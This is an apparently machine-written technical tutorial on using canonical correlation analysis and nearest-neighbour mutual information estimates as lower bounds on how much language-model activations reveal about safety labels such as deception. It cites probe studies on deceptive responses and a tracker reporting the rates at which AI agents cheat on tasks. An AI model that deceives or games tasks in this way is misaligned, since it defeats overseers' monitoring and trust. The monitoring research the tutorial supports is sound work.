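# Nearest-neighbour mutual information estimates as lower bounds on safety-relevant information in model activations

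## Activations, labels and mutual information

Nearest-neighbour mutual information estimation measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, using only the distances between sampled points. Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published its standard form in 2004. It can estimate how much information a neural network's internal state holds about a safety-relevant property, such as whether the answer in progress is deceptive. That state consists of thousands of numbers, too many for nearest-neighbour distances to work well. The analyst therefore first compresses it to a few numbers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations most correlated with the label for that property. Compression can lose information about the label but cannot create any, which is the argument for treating the result as a lower bound on the information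 in the full state.

### The activation vector and the label

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of $d$ numbers for each token, where $d$ is fixed by the architecture. This list is the activation vector $T$, a point in $d$-dimensional space. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted a linear classifier to the last token's activations at one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier had 3,584 weights, one for each coordinate.

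The safety-relevant label, $Y$, is the value that someone records for each example, usually yes or no, even if that value is wrong. Wu and Wei built datasets for six such labels, including whether a factual statement is false, whether an assistant is agreeing with a user's false claim, and whether a request wrapped in a jailbreak template is harmful. Deception is harder to label because the word normally implies intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid this problem by labelling "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. For their training data, they accept only cases they can decide from the transcript alone, such as a reply that contradicts a tool result. They estimate that about 0.74% of their labels are still wrong.

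The usual way to connect $T$ with $Y$ is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the label from activations. Probes take little compute to run, and Wu and Wei call them a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. But a probe's score depends on how the probe works and how many labelled examples it was trained on, as well as on what the activations contain. Wu and Wei measured the effect of the number of labels on true and false statements, using a probe that covers every layer and every token. To get halfway from chance to its best achievable error, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. The number of labels also changes which probe design performs best, since a simple last-token probe approaches its own best error with fewer labels, but the larger probe overtakes it once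 labels are plentiful.

So a poor probe score can mean either that the activations lack the information or that the probe failed to extract it. Mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of $T$ and $Y$, not on any classifier. An estimate from a finite sample still depends somewhat on the method and sample size, as a probe score does, but the quantity being estimated stays the same.

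Researchers already ask the question in this form, usually on a smaller scale. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) ranks single features of a language model by their mutual information with a harmful-or-harmless label. Adding up the scores of single features does not generally give the information in the whole vector. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign whenever an answer is honest and opposite signs whenever it is deceptive, and each is positive half the time in both cases. The two coordinates together then determine the label, although neither has any information about it alone.

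### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon set out the underlying theory in 1948. The entropy of a label is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at anything else:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y).$$

The unit is the bit for logarithms to base 2 and the nat for natural logarithms. One nat is $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.443 bits. A yes-or-no label has its maximum entropy, 1 bit (0.693 nat), when it is true half the time, and an entropy of zero when it is always true.

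Now suppose the activation vector is known and takes the value $t$. The probabilities of the label shift from $p(y)$ to $p(y \mid t)$, and these have an entropy of their own. Averaging that entropy over all the values $T$ can take gives the conditional entropy,

$$H(Y \mid T) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[-\sum_y p(y \mid t)\,\log p(y \mid t)\Big],$$

which is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the activations are known. Mutual information is the difference:

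$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The right-hand form averages, over examples, the logarithm of the factor by which seeing $t$ multiplies the probability of the example's true label. A single example's contribution is negative when a misleading activation lowers that probability, but the average is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $T$ and $Y$ are independent. It is therefore positive for any kind of dependence, including the matching-signs case above, where every linear correlation with the label is zero.

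Because $Y$ takes separate values such as yes and no, $H(Y \mid T)$ cannot fall below zero. Hence

$$0 \le I(T;Y) \le H(Y).$$

The mutual information between the activations $T$ and a label cannot exceed the label's entropy, however large the network is and however many coordinates $T$ has. Activations therefore carry at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no label.

Label errors further lower the maximum mutual information achievable in practice. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their dataset exactly, so its label entropy is 1 bit. If 0.74% of the labels are wrong, and the errors fall at random on both classes, then activations that perfectly determined the correct label would hold only about 0.94 bit about the recorded label.

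### Base rates

Most safety-relevant behaviour is far from balanced, and its frequency varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security startup's tests as of December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a news report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives further rates from the same tests, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

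Take "the agent cheated in this run" as the label and treat each rate as its base rate, the proportion of examples for which the label is true. The entropies follow from the formula. For GPT-6.2 Astra,

$$H(Y) = -0.008\log_2 0.008 - 0.992\log_2 0.992 \approx 0.056 + 0.011 = 0.067 \text{ bit}.$$

| Model | Cheating rate | Label entropy (bits) | Accuracy of the best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
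| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.067 | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.247 | 95.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.402 | 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.000 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.952 | 62.8% |

An estimate of 0.067 bit would mean that Astra's activations remove all uncertainty about cheating, while the same estimate for Grok 4.7 would leave 93% of the uncertainty. Raw bits are therefore not comparable across models with different base rates, and anyone who reports them should also report the share $I(T;Y)/H(Y)$, which runs from 0 to 1.

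The last column shows that accuracy also has a base-rate problem. A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "no" would be 99.2% accurate on Astra.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of this from a robot rather than a language model. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the label was whether the wax had overheated. With images from an ordinary colour camera, a linear probe on the encoded images was right 87.0% of the time, yet the estimated share of label entropy was only 0.221. With infrared images, the accuracy was 96.9% and the share 0.801. Accuracy differed by only about ten points, even though the probe mostly missed overheating with the colour camera and mostly caught it with infrared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, also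 showed the difference, at 62.6% for the colour camera and 98.3% for infrared.

Their wax data came from 40 trajectories, and a tenth of those were used for evaluation, so the exact decimals are not very reliable. The shares are also lower bounds, because Kim and colleagues computed them from the probe's predicted probabilities. A better classifier might have found more information in the colour images.

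### A running example with two Gaussians

The true mutual information is known in the following example. Suppose honest and deceptive answers are equally common, with the label coded as $+1$ for deceptive and $-1$ for honest. Along one direction in activation space, the position $t$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $+1$ for deceptive answers and $-1$ for honest ones, and standard deviation 1 for both. The rest of the activation vector is noise unrelated to the label or to $t$.

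Bayes' rule gives the probability of deception at each position:

$$P(Y = +1 \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2t}}.$$

At $t = 0$ this is one half, and the full 1 bit of uncertainty remains. At $t = 1$ it is 0.88, which leaves 0.53 bit. At $t = 2$ it is 0.98, which leaves 0.13 bit.

Communications engineers call this set-up the binary-input Gaussian channel. A sender transmits $+1$ or $-1$, and the receiver gets that number with noise added. *Lattice Coding for Downlink Multiuser Transmission* (2019) gives the channel's capacity, which here equals the mutual information, as an integral. The integral has no closed-form solution, as Yang, Jin and Yang (2017) note in *A simple upper bound on the capacity of BI-AWGN channel*, so it has to be computed numerically.

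That takes only a few lines. The two classes mirror each other, so it is enough to average over the deceptive one. When the label is $+1$, the remaining uncertainty at $t$ contributes $-\ln P(Y=+1 \mid t) = \ln(1 + e^{-2t})$, and so

$$H(Y \mid T) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(t-1)^2/2}\, \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-2t}\right) dt \ \text{ nats}.$$

Evaluating the integrand at whole numbers, one unit apart, and adding up the products approximates the integral:

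| $t$ | Gaussian density | $\ln(1+e^{-2t})$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00013 | 6.00248 | 0.00080 |
| −2 | 0.00443 | 4.01815 | 0.01781 |
| −1 | 0.05399 | 2.12693 | 0.11483 |
| 0 | 0.24197 | 0.69315 | 0.16772 |
| 1 | 0.39894 | 0.12693 | 0.05064 |
| 2 | 0.24197 | 0.01815 | 0.00439 |
| 3 | 0.05399 | 0.00248 | 0.00013 |

The products sum to 0.3563, and points further out add almost nothing. Since $H(Y) = \ln 2 = 0.6931$ nat, the mutual information is $0.6931 - 0.3563 = 0.3368$ nat, or 0.486 bit. Halving the spacing does not change any of the four decimals. The code in notebook.community's *Capacity of the Binary-Input AWGN (BI-AWGN) Channel* uses an equivalent method, integrating to get the entropy of the received signal and then subtracting the entropy of the noise.

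So the activations remove a little under half of the uncertainty about deception. The best possible classifier, which answers "deceptive" whenever $t$ is positive, is right 84.1% of the time. Its yes-or-no answers carry only 0.369 bit of information about the label. The other 0.117 bit is in how far $t$ is from zero. An answer is more likely to be right when $t$ is farther from zero, but accuracy doesn't measure this difference.

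If deception occurs in only 0.8% of cases and both Gaussians stay the same, numerical integration gives a mutual information of about 0.022 bit, less than a twentieth of the earlier figure. The best classifier reaches 99.23% accuracy, against 99.20% for always answering "honest". The share $I/H(Y)$ falls much less, from 49% to 32%. Dividing by the label entropy puts measurements on a common scale, but the result still depends on how common the behaviour is, so any report of results should give the base rate beside the share.

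### From a sample to an estimate

The densities of real activations are unknown, so $I$ has to be estimated from a finite set of labelled examples. An estimator is a rule that turns such a sample into a number, $\hat I$, meant to approximate $I$. Its bias is its average error over repeated samples, $\mathbb{E}[\hat I] - I$, and its variance, $\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat I - \mathbb{E}[\hat I])^2\big]$, measures how much $\hat I$ varies from sample to sample around its own average. More data reduces the variance of any sensible estimator, but bias can persist. Upward bias is a problem for a lower bound because it can push the estimate above the information the activations hold.

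In the running example, an analyst who knows both Gaussians can estimate the mutual information by averaging $\log_2 \big(p(y \mid t)/p(y)\big)$ over a sample. This estimator is unbiased, but its terms have a standard deviation of about 0.81 bit, so its standard error is about 0.08 bit with 100 examples and about 0.026 bit with 1,000. An analyst who has to infer the densities from the same sample should not expect to do better.

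Held-out data are examples kept out of the fitting of a projection or classifier and used to evaluate it. Wu and Wei keep a fixed test set of 36,000 examples per dataset, with no overlap with the training data. Held-out data are essential when $d$ is large. With 3,584 coordinates and 1,000 examples in general position, some direction separates the two classes perfectly however the labels are assigned, even by coin flips. Pure noise would therefore appear to hold the full label entropy if measured on those same 1,000 examples, but the separation would vanish on new ones.

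The whole procedure has four steps:

1. **Split the data:** divide the labelled examples into a set for fitting and a held-out set.
2. **Project:** use CCA on the fitting set to choose a matrix $W$, and multiply each held-out activation vector by it to get a few numbers, $Z$.
3. **Estimate:** compute the mutual information between $Z$ and $Y$ on the held-out examples from the distances between neighbouring points.
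4. **Read the result as a lower bound:** take the estimate as a conservative figure for $I(T;Y)$, on the strength of the data processing inequality, the theorem that no processing of $T$ that ignores $Y$ can add information about $Y$.

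## The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality is a theorem about three random variables, which here are the label $Y$, the activation vector $T$ and the projection $Z$. They form a Markov chain, written $Y \to T \to Z$, when their joint distribution factorises as

$$p(y,t,z) = p(y)\,p(t \mid y)\,p(z \mid t).$$

The last factor does not contain $y$, so for a given $t$ the label makes no further difference to $Z$. In other words, $Y$ and $Z$ are conditionally independent given $T$. For every such chain,

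$$I(Z;Y) \le I(T;Y).$$

Xie shows in *Lecture 4* that reversing the arrows of a Markov chain gives another Markov chain. The arrows therefore don't represent causes or order in time, so it doesn't matter whether the label was recorded before or after the model computed its activations.

### Proof and projection loss

The proof needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information

$$I(T;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid T,Z).$$

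This is how much learning $T$ reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, when $Z$ is already known. It is never negative, because extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty.

Now take the information that $T$ and $Z$ jointly hold about the label, $I(Y;T,Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T,Z)$. Subtracting and adding $H(Y \mid Z)$ splits it one way, and doing the same with $H(Y \mid T)$ splits it another way. Both are cases of the chain rule for mutual information:

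$$I(Y;T,Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y \mid Z) = I(T;Y) + I(Z;Y \mid T).$$

In a Markov chain the final term is zero, since $Z$ has nothing to add about $Y$ once $T$ is given. That leaves

$$I(T;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y \mid Z),$$

and the inequality follows because $I(T;Y \mid Z) \ge 0$.

The identity is more useful than the inequality because it gives the exact size of the gap. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) states the theorem as this identity. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, call the gap "relevant information loss". When $Z$ is a projection, the gap is the projection loss.

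In the two-Gaussian example, the best classifier's yes-or-no answer $Z$ is a function of the activations, and replacing the activations with it loses $I(T;Y \mid Z) = 0.117$ bit of the original 0.486.

A poorly chosen projection loses more information. Suppose an analyst keeps only $z = (t+n)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal mixture of the informative coordinate $t$ and one noise coordinate $n$, which is also Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The class means move from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.707$, while the spread stays the same. Numerical integration gives $I(Z;Y) \approx 0.29$ bit, a projection loss of just under 0.2 bit.

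Losses add up over successive steps, and a later step cannot recover what an earlier one discarded. If an analyst compresses the activations to 100 numbers $U$ and then compresses those to 3 numbers $Z$, the total loss is $I(T;Y \mid U) + I(U;Y \mid Z)$. Geiger and Kubin note that losses add in this way for any cascade of deterministic functions.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that the layers of a simple feed-forward network also form a cascade, so information about the label can only fall or stay level from one layer to the next. This does not carry over to a single token's activation vector in a language model, because attention moves information between tokens, making the vector at the next layer depend on other tokens' activations as well. Information about the label at the last token can therefore rise with depth, and the inequality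 does not imply that early layers hold the most.

### When the projection loses nothing

Equality holds exactly when $I(T;Y \mid Z) = 0$, meaning that $T$ has nothing to add about the label once $Z$ is given. Statisticians then call $Z$ sufficient for $Y$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* gives a test for this, Fisher's factorisation criterion. A function $Z = g(T)$ is sufficient when the density of the activations splits into two factors,

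$$p(t \mid y) = g_y(z)\,h(t),$$

where only the first depends on the label, and the activations enter that first factor only through $z$.

The running example satisfies this condition. Given the label, the density of the whole vector is the Gaussian density of $t$ multiplied by the density of the noise, which does not depend on the label. Keeping $t$ alone therefore preserves all 0.486 bit, however many coordinates the vector has. One-to-one transformations are always sufficient, so rotating the activation space or changing the units of a coordinate does not change the true mutual information.

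For a yes-or-no label, the probability of "yes" given the full activation vector $T$ in principle keeps all the information $T$ carries about the label. But that probability can be a complicated function of $T$, and a matrix can only produce linear combinations of the entries of $T$. A linear projection therefore keeps all the information exactly when the probability depends on $T$ only through the combinations that the matrix keeps.

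### Applying it to a fixed matrix

Let $W$ be a matrix with $d$ columns and a few rows, and let $Z = WT$. For a given $t$, the projection is $Wt$ with certainty, whatever the label. The factorisation holds and so does the inequality. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a shorter proof for this case: knowing both $T$ and $WT$ is the same as knowing $T$, so

$$H(Y \mid T) = H(Y \mid T, WT) \le H(Y \mid WT).$$

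The inequality does not require Gaussian activations, a linear relation between activations and label, or a well-chosen $W$. A matrix of random numbers also gives a true lower bound, though probably a loose one. The map can also be random, as long as the probability of each output depends only on the input (*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, 2019). Rounding $Z$ or adding independent noise to it is therefore allowed. Deleting a row of $W$ is a form of processing, so adding a row can never reduce the true value of $I(Z;Y)$.

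The word "fixed" matters because CCA uses labels to choose $W$. Those labels come from the fitting set, so $W$ is a constant for the held-out examples and does not depend on their labels. This would not be true if the analyst fitted $W$ on the evaluation data.

The chain fails when the map depends on the label of the example it transforms. In an example adapted from Xie's lecture, let $T$ and the label $Y$ be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, so that $I(T;Y) = 0$. Let the map return $Z = T + Y$. A result of 0 or 2 reveals the label and a result of 1 gives no information about it, so $I(Z;Y) = 0.5$ bit, all of it added by the map. The proof requires $I(Z;Y \mid T) = 0$, but here it is 1 bit, because subtracting $T$ from $Z$ gives the label.

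Ordinary preprocessing can accidentally add information about the label to the activations. This can happen when researchers subtract the mean of its own class from each example, or when they take activations at the false sentence for deceptive answers but at the last token for honest ones.

A milder case arises when the map uses other information about the example. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, trained probes to recognise deceptive responses and centred the data separately for each source dataset. Dataset membership is informative about the label. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-32B gave deceptive responses to 47% of the items in one dataset and 27% in another. If $D$ is the dataset, the map's input is the pair $(T,D)$, so the inequality limits the result to $I(T,D;Y)$, which can be larger than $I(T;Y)$. Asad and colleagues measured classification performance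 and made no claim about mutual information, but the caution applies to anyone who reuses their set-up to estimate it.

### Errors in the label

Recorded labels contain mistakes, and the inequality applies to them as well. Let $Y^*$ be the true label and $Y$ the recorded one. If the errors ignore the activations, so that the chance of a mistake depends at most on the true label, then $T \to Y^* \to Y$ is a Markov chain and

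$$I(T;Y) \le I(T;Y^*).$$

*Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses the same two-way expansion to prove that noisy labels are never more informative than clean ones about the process that generated them. Projection and label noise can therefore lower the true mutual information but never raise it: $I(Z;Y) \le I(T;Y) \le I(T;Y^*)$.

Take a balanced true label that the activations determine completely, so $I(T;Y^*) = 1$ bit, and flip each label at random with probability 10%. The recorded label is still balanced, and $H(Y) = 1$ bit. For a given activation vector the recorded label is wrong one time in ten, which leaves an uncertainty of

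$$H(Y \mid T) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bit}.$$

The measured information is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bit. Errors in a tenth of the labels have removed almost half of the information.

The size of the loss varies, but it has a minimum. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys limits on the share of information that can survive a noisy step. For random flips at rate $\delta$, the limit is $(1-2\delta)^2$, or 64% at a flip rate of 10%. In *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs*, Guo (2026) proved a tighter limit for two yes-or-no variables. If the largest share that can survive for that pair is 64%, the two variables can have at most 0.531 bit of mutual information, and the balanced label with symmetric flips reaches this maximum.

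The same 10% flip rate gives these results in three cases:

| Case | Information about the true label (bits) | Information about the recorded label (bits) | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced label, activations determine it | 1.000 | 0.531 | 53% |
| Two-Gaussian example | 0.486 | 0.281 | 58% |
| Label true in 0.8% of cases, activations determine it | 0.067 | 0.020 | 30% |

The errors have the largest effect on the rare label. Most of its recorded positives are now wrong, and its entropy has risen from 0.067 to 0.489 bit. The measured information is only 4% of that entropy, even though the activations completely determine the true label.

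Measurements that are each lower bounds can still rank the true values in the wrong order. *L_DMI* (2019) gives a counterexample with two classifiers and a noise process that flips 20% of one class and 40% of the other. The first classifier's output has more information about the true labels, 0.0242 nat against 0.0224, but the second's has very slightly more about the noisy labels, 0.00323 nat against 0.00321. An analyst who compares layers by their measured information could rank them wrongly in the same way.

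All of this, including the earlier figure of 0.94 bit for the labels of Hollinsworth and colleagues, assumes that the labelling errors do not depend on the activations. That assumption often fails, because the annotator usually reads text that the activations also reflect. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) calls such errors instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of a wrong label varies with the example and can also vary with the annotator.

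Suppose half of all answers sound evasive, and tone is unrelated to deception. The annotator judges 80% of answers correctly and labels the other 20% by tone alone, marking the evasive ones as deceptive. Tone gives the right label half the time, so 10% of the labels are wrong, as before. If the activations encode tone but nothing about deception, their true information about deception is zero. But an evasive answer has a 60% chance of a "deceptive" label, so the measured information is about 0.029 bit. In a more extreme case, the activations match the annotator's verdict every time, including the errors. With a balanced label and 10% of verdicts wrong in each class, the measured information is 1 bit and the true information is 0.531 bit, the reverse of the worked example above.

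The error rate alone therefore cannot show whether the measured figure is too low or too high. Asad and colleagues took their labels from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which they gave each question with the tested model's reasoning and answer. The labels agreed well with human judgements, scoring an F1 (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 for deceptive responses. But the human annotators also read the reasoning and answer, so they could have made the same mistakes as GPT-5-Nano. The activations came from a model processing the same response. Leaving out the reasoning in one version of the test barely changed the probe's performance, but the answer was still an input to both the labels and the activations.

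### True values and estimates

The theorem applies to the true joint distribution of $Y$, $T$ and $Z$. Estimates from a finite sample can violate it, and Geiger's review reports that this happened in several studies of neural networks. Some of those studies sorted activations into bins before computing the information. The binned version of a layer is a function of that layer, but not generally of the previous layer's binned version, so the binned layers don't form a Markov chain.

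Estimates can also be impossibly low. Geiger cites an estimate of about 1 for the information in the last layer of a network that classified handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, implies that the layer held at least 3.0 bits (2.1 nats) if the ten digits were equally common. That is at least twice the estimate, whether the estimate was in bits or nats.

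For the same reason, an estimate can rise after projection. *Generalizing Geometric Partition Entropy for the Estimation of Mutual Information* (2024) tested the Kraskov estimator on data whose true mutual information grows with the number of dimensions, and found that the estimates fell as dimensions were added. If the estimate for the full activation vector is far too low, a few projected coordinates can easily give a higher one, even though the true information has fallen or stayed the same. Even a one-to-one change of coordinates can alter an estimate. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) point out in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that the true value stays the same under all such changes, but no estimator can. Nearest-neighbour estimates can change because stretching one coordinate changes which points are neighbours.

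*Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024), a dissertation, therefore states the inequality for reduced data with the proviso "save for possible statistical fluctuations". The identity shows how large those fluctuations have to be to matter. Writing $\hat I(Z;Y)$ for the estimate,

$$\hat I(Z;Y) = I(T;Y) - I(T;Y \mid Z) + \big[\hat I(Z;Y) - I(Z;Y)\big].$$

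The term in brackets is the estimation error. The estimate exceeds the information in the full activations exactly when this error is larger than the projection loss, so when the projection loses less information, a smaller error is enough to invalidate the lower bound.

In the running example, keeping $t$ alone causes no projection loss, so an unbiased estimate will exceed $I(T;Y)$ in roughly half of all samples. Using the equal mixture of $t$ and noise causes a loss of just under 0.2 bit. In the mixture case, an analyst who knows both densities and has 100 examples gets a standard error of about 0.074 bit, so the estimate would have to be more than two and a half standard errors too high to exceed $I(T;Y)$.

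## Projecting activations by canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis uses the labels in the fitting set to choose a better projection matrix than a random one. It takes two sets of variables recorded on the same examples, here the $d$ coordinates of the activation vector and one or more numbers that encode the label. It finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums have the highest possible correlation, called the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The next pair of sums has the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until there are as many pairs as variables in the smaller set. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936.

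### The algorithm

Let $\Sigma_T$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, $\Sigma_Y$ that of the label numbers, and $\Sigma_{TY}$ the matrix of covariances between the two sets. Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, give the solution in closed form, which amounts to four steps:

1. Subtract the fitting-set mean from every activation coordinate and every label number.
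2. Whiten both sides: multiply the activations by $\Sigma_T^{-1/2}$ and the label numbers by $\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$. The variables on each side then have variance 1 and no correlation with each other.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance of the whitened variables, which factors it into two rotations and a diagonal matrix: $\Sigma_T^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{TY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2} = U R V^\top$. The diagonal entries of $R$ are the canonical correlations, largest first.
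4. Keep the first $k$ columns of $U$ and set $W = U_k^\top \Sigma_T^{-1/2}$.

Computation time grows with the cube of the larger dimension, so a few thousand coordinates take seconds on an ordinary computer. Because of the whitening, the units of the activations don't matter. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, and the projected values can change only in sign.

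### How many directions a label yields

To use CCA with a label that has $C$ classes, the analyst encodes it as $C$ columns, with a 1 in the column of the example's class and 0 in the others. The cross-covariance between the activations and column $c$ is $p_c(\mu_c - \mu)$, where $p_c$ is the proportion of examples in the class, $\mu_c$ the class mean and $\mu$ the overall mean. These $C$ vectors sum to zero, so at most $C-1$ of them are linearly independent, and CCA finds at most $C-1$ directions with a non-zero correlation. (In practice the analyst drops one column, because the covariance matrix of all $C$ has no inverse.)

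A yes-or-no label therefore yields one direction, and $Z$ is a single number. Let $b$ be the base rate and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ the difference between the class means. The whitened cross-covariance has only one column, so the decomposition is trivial, and the direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma_T^{-1}\delta.$$

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes, instead uses $S^{-1}\delta$, where $S$ is the average covariance within the classes. The two directions are the same. The total covariance is $\Sigma_T = S + b(1-b)\,\delta\delta^\top$, so

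$$\Sigma_T S^{-1}\delta = \big(1 + b(1-b)D^2\big)\,\delta, \qquad D^2 = \delta^\top S^{-1}\delta,$$

and multiplying both sides by $\Sigma_T^{-1}$ shows that $S^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma_T^{-1}\delta$ differ only by a constant. Here $D$ is the distance between the class means in units of the within-class spread. *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) notes the same equivalence for any number of classes. Zhang and Gaynanova (2018), in *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data*, write the $C-1$ discriminant directions as the inverse covariance multiplied by contrasts between the class means.

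With a yes-or-no label, the second and third CCA directions have zero correlation with the label. The method requires only that they be uncorrelated with the first, so computing three directions doesn't give a richer projection than computing one.

Richer labels can yield more directions, but the number depends on how the labels are encoded. A severity score from 1 to 5 gives one direction if it is encoded as a single number and up to four if each grade is a class. Suppose instead that each statement has three yes-or-no labels: whether it is false, whether the model believes it to be false, and whether it is harmful. These give up to three directions if they are encoded as three columns and up to seven if each of the eight combinations is its own class.

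### When one direction is enough

With a yes-or-no label, CCA reduces thousands of coordinates to one number. This loses nothing if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $S$. To see this, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two class densities:

$$\ln\frac{p(t \mid 1)}{p(t \mid 0)} = -\tfrac12 (t-\mu_1)^\top S^{-1}(t-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (t-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(t-\mu_0).$$

The quadratic term $t^\top S^{-1} t$ appears once with each sign and cancels, because the two covariances are equal. What remains is

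$$\ln\frac{p(t \mid 1)}{p(t \mid 0)} = \delta^\top S^{-1} t + \text{constant}.$$

The activations enter only through $\delta^\top S^{-1}t$, which is the CCA projection up to scale. By Bayes' rule, the label's probability given $t$ then depends only on $Z$, so $Z$ is sufficient and the projection loss is zero. If the covariances differ, the quadratic term remains and one direction is generally not sufficient.

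Adding a second coordinate $m$ to the running example shows why the inverse covariance matters. This coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it has no information about deception, but it has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in $t$. CCA uses this correlation to remove part of the noise by choosing the direction $t - 0.8m$. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.6, so the classes are further apart relative to their spread. Numerical integration gives 0.824 bit of information about deception along this direction, compared with 0.486 bit for $t$ alone. The difference between the class means points along $t$ only, so projecting onto it would lose 0.338 bit.

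### The Gaussian formula and its misuse

When the activations and the label numbers are jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations also give the mutual information:

$$I(T;Y) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \log\left(1-\rho_i^2\right).$$

CCA forms pairs of linear combinations, one from each set of variables, that correlate only within the pair. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated pairs are independent, so the mutual information is the sum of $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_i^2)$ over the pairs, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation within pair $i$. Tsur and colleagues prove that in this case no projection to $k$ dimensions on each side keeps more information than the first $k$ CCA directions.

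A yes-or-no label is not Gaussian, and the formula is wrong for it. From the equations above,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{b(1-b)D^2}{1+b(1-b)D^2}, \qquad -\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2) = \tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+b(1-b)D^2\big).$$

In the running example, $D = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so $\rho^2 = 0.5$ and the formula gives 0.5 bit. The true value is 0.486, so the error is easy to miss. But the formula's value grows without limit as $D$ increases, while the true information cannot exceed $H(Y)$. With means at $\pm 3$ instead of $\pm 1$, $\rho^2$ is 0.9 and the formula gives 1.66 bits about a label with an entropy of 1 bit. The excess is larger relative to the entropy when the label is rare. With means still at $\pm 3$ and a base rate of 0.8%, the formula gives 0.181 bit, nearly three times the label entropy of 0.067 bit.

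This mistake also appears in the literature on nearest-neighbour estimation. An appendix to *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) claimed that a given set of covariances implies a lower bound on mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) retracted the claim because the solution in the original proof was generally a saddle point rather than a minimum. Its counterexample is a distribution with a weight of $1-\epsilon$ on a single point and the rest in a narrow Gaussian somewhere else. As the Gaussian narrows, the correlation approaches 1, but the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of which part a sample came from, which is 0.081 bit for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

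The bound does hold when each variable is Gaussian on its own, as Foster and Grassberger showed. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) needs only one variable to be Gaussian, so its result covers yes-or-no labels. An analyst can meet this condition by replacing each projected value with the Gaussian quantile for its rank before computing the correlation. In the running example, this lowers $\rho^2$ from 0.5 to 0.478, and the formula gives 0.469 bit, a valid bound just below the true value. But after this step the formula can't exceed 0.73 bit for a balanced label, even if the classes don't overlap, because the squared correlation between a Gaussian variable and such a label is at most $2/\pi$.

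It is therefore better to use CCA only to choose the direction, and to measure the information with another method. Einig, Palud and colleagues (2024) faced a similar choice in *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions*, where they ranked the spectral lines that astronomers use to study gas clouds. They note that canonical correlations combine into one interpretable number if both sets of variables are normally distributed. They used the Kraskov estimator because it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

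### Overfitting

The results so far use exact means and covariances, but an analyst has to estimate them. With 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma_T$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

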